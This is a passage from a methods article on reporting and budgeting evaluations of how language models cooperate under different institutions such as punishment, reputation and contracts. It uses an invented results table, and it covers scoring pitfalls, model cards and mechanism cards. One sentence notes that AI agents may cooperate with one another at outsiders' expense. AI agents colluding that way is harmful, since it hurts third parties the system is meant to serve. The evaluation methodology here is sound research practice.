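The report's main table should give every cell, so that readers can check the claims that matter to them. In the invented example below, both models played one game under four institutions, with five prompts and ten runs per prompt, giving 50 runs per model in each row. The intervals use the variances from the earlier example and allow for variation across both prompts and runs. The cooperation rates exclude failed parses, which are replies in which the software couldn't find a valid move.

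| Institution | Model A, version of 1 August: cooperation, % (95% interval) | Model B, version of 15 July: cooperation, % (95% interval) | A's lead, points (95% interval) | Failed parses, A / B (%) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62 (52 to 72) | 45 (35 to 55) | 17 (2 to 32) | 0 / 1 | A ahead |
| Punishment | 65 (55 to 75) | 84 (74 to 94) | −19 (−34 to −4) | 1 / 0 | B ahead: reversal |
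| Reputation | 58 (48 to 68) | 52 (42 to 62) | 6 (−9 to 21) | 1 / 1 | Unclear |
| Contracts | 80 (70 to 90) | 88 (78 to 98) | −8 (−23 to 7) | 2 / 9 | Unclear |

The table supports a reversal between baseline and punishment, because the interval for each lead excludes zero. B also has the higher average with contracts, but its lead is not clear enough to count as a second reversal.

The contracts row shows why the table needs a column for failed parses. If the researchers leave those replies out, B leads A by 8 points, 88% to 80%. If they count them as defections, the lead shrinks to 2 points, 80% to 78%. The right choice depends on the purpose of the comparison. A platform may have to treat a reply it can't parse as a refusal, but a researcher interested in a model's intentions would not.

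Gringras reports safety scores both with unreadable answers counted as unsafe and with them left out, and the choice can change the direction of an effect. One scaffold lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 1.6 points under the first method and raised it by 0.6 points under the second.

Faulty scoring can also produce a number that looks valid. In a smaller test by Gringras, two scaffolds differed by 48 points on multiple-choice questions because the scoring program matched any single capital letter and counted the word "I" as an answer. Correcting the program reduced the gap to 15 points. Reading the raw replies revealed the error, so researchers should publish those as well.

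Alongside the table, the report should give the full prompts and payoffs, the partners and their versions, the dates of the runs, the results for each prompt, and the share of comprehension questions each model answered correctly. It should also name any tested model that helped build or score the experiment. For example, Gringras tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which was also the main model Gringras used to build the software for the safety tests. Gringras disclosed this, repeated the analysis without Opus, and called for an independent replication.

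Papers often omit such details. Anand examined 227 papers that compared AI systems with a language model as the grader. Only about one in five reported whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once and, by an automated count, just under half gave any measure of uncertainty.

### Cards for models and cards for institutions

Three proposals would make tables like this more common. Gringras suggests that AI companies add a scorecard to the model cards they publish. It would show the safety rate for every benchmark and scaffold, and would deliberately leave out an overall score. For each harmful effect, it would also give the number of cases needed to produce one extra failure. If a rule reduced cooperation from 80% to 75%, for example, there would be one extra defection in every 20 decisions.

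Chupilkin wants researchers who simulate societies of AI agents to vary institutions as routinely as they already vary models and prompts. Their reports would describe who meets whom, who acts first, what each agent can see, how individual choices produce a collective result, and whether agents can revise a decision or leave. Many of these details would otherwise look like technical settings.

Tewolde proposes a mechanism card for each institution. It would list what the institution requires from a platform, which outcomes the theory guarantees, exactly which version the researchers tested, how well it worked and what safety failures they saw. A card for contracts might state that the platform must be able to enforce payments, that cooperation is a possible equilibrium but not the only one, and that players chose the contract by vote. Tewolde also wants the card to record harm to outsiders,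 since agents may cooperate with one another at everyone else's expense.

A model card and a mechanism card would both include the result for that model under that mechanism. A single cooperation score on the model card, or only an average over models on the mechanism card, would hide interactions between model and mechanism. Both cards should therefore report the result for each pairing they cover. They would also need updating, because a new model version could change that model's results under every mechanism.

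### Cost and coverage

The runs can be cheap. At the prices that Han and colleagues paid for short two-player games, the 600 games in the design above would cost about $1 to $20 per model. A game with five players and 20 rounds has five times as many decisions, and messages and long histories add to the price. Building an institution, testing it and checking that the models understand it often takes more resources than running the games.

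A pilot study can show where to spend the budget. Messing compared 360 possible designs for a test in which language models judged the safety of other models' answers. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cost nine times as much and cut the standard error by 49%. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the one-prompt, one-judge design and reduced the error by only another 5%.

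Researchers should use the pilot to plan for a minimum detectable difference rather than a particular coefficient. The coefficient depends on how much models differ from one another, which is hard to estimate from a few models, as Gringras's interval shows. The minimum detectable difference depends only on the error. In Anand's data, the minimum detectable difference was uncertain by about 7% either way, while the variance between systems was uncertain by more than 100%.

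Adding institutions without adding runs can reduce precision only slightly. In the invented example, spreading each model's 300 runs over twelve institutions instead of six raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.81. Each institution then has 25 runs per model instead of 50, but the smallest detectable gap under any one institution grows only from 15 points to 17, because much of the error comes from the five prompts.

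If the budget is too small for the full design, researchers should cut runs per cell first. Going from ten runs to one lowers the coefficient only from 0.74 to 0.71, although keeping at least two lets the study measure its own noise. Using a single prompt with ten runs lowers it to 0.56, and testing a single institution with all five prompts lowers it to 0.38.
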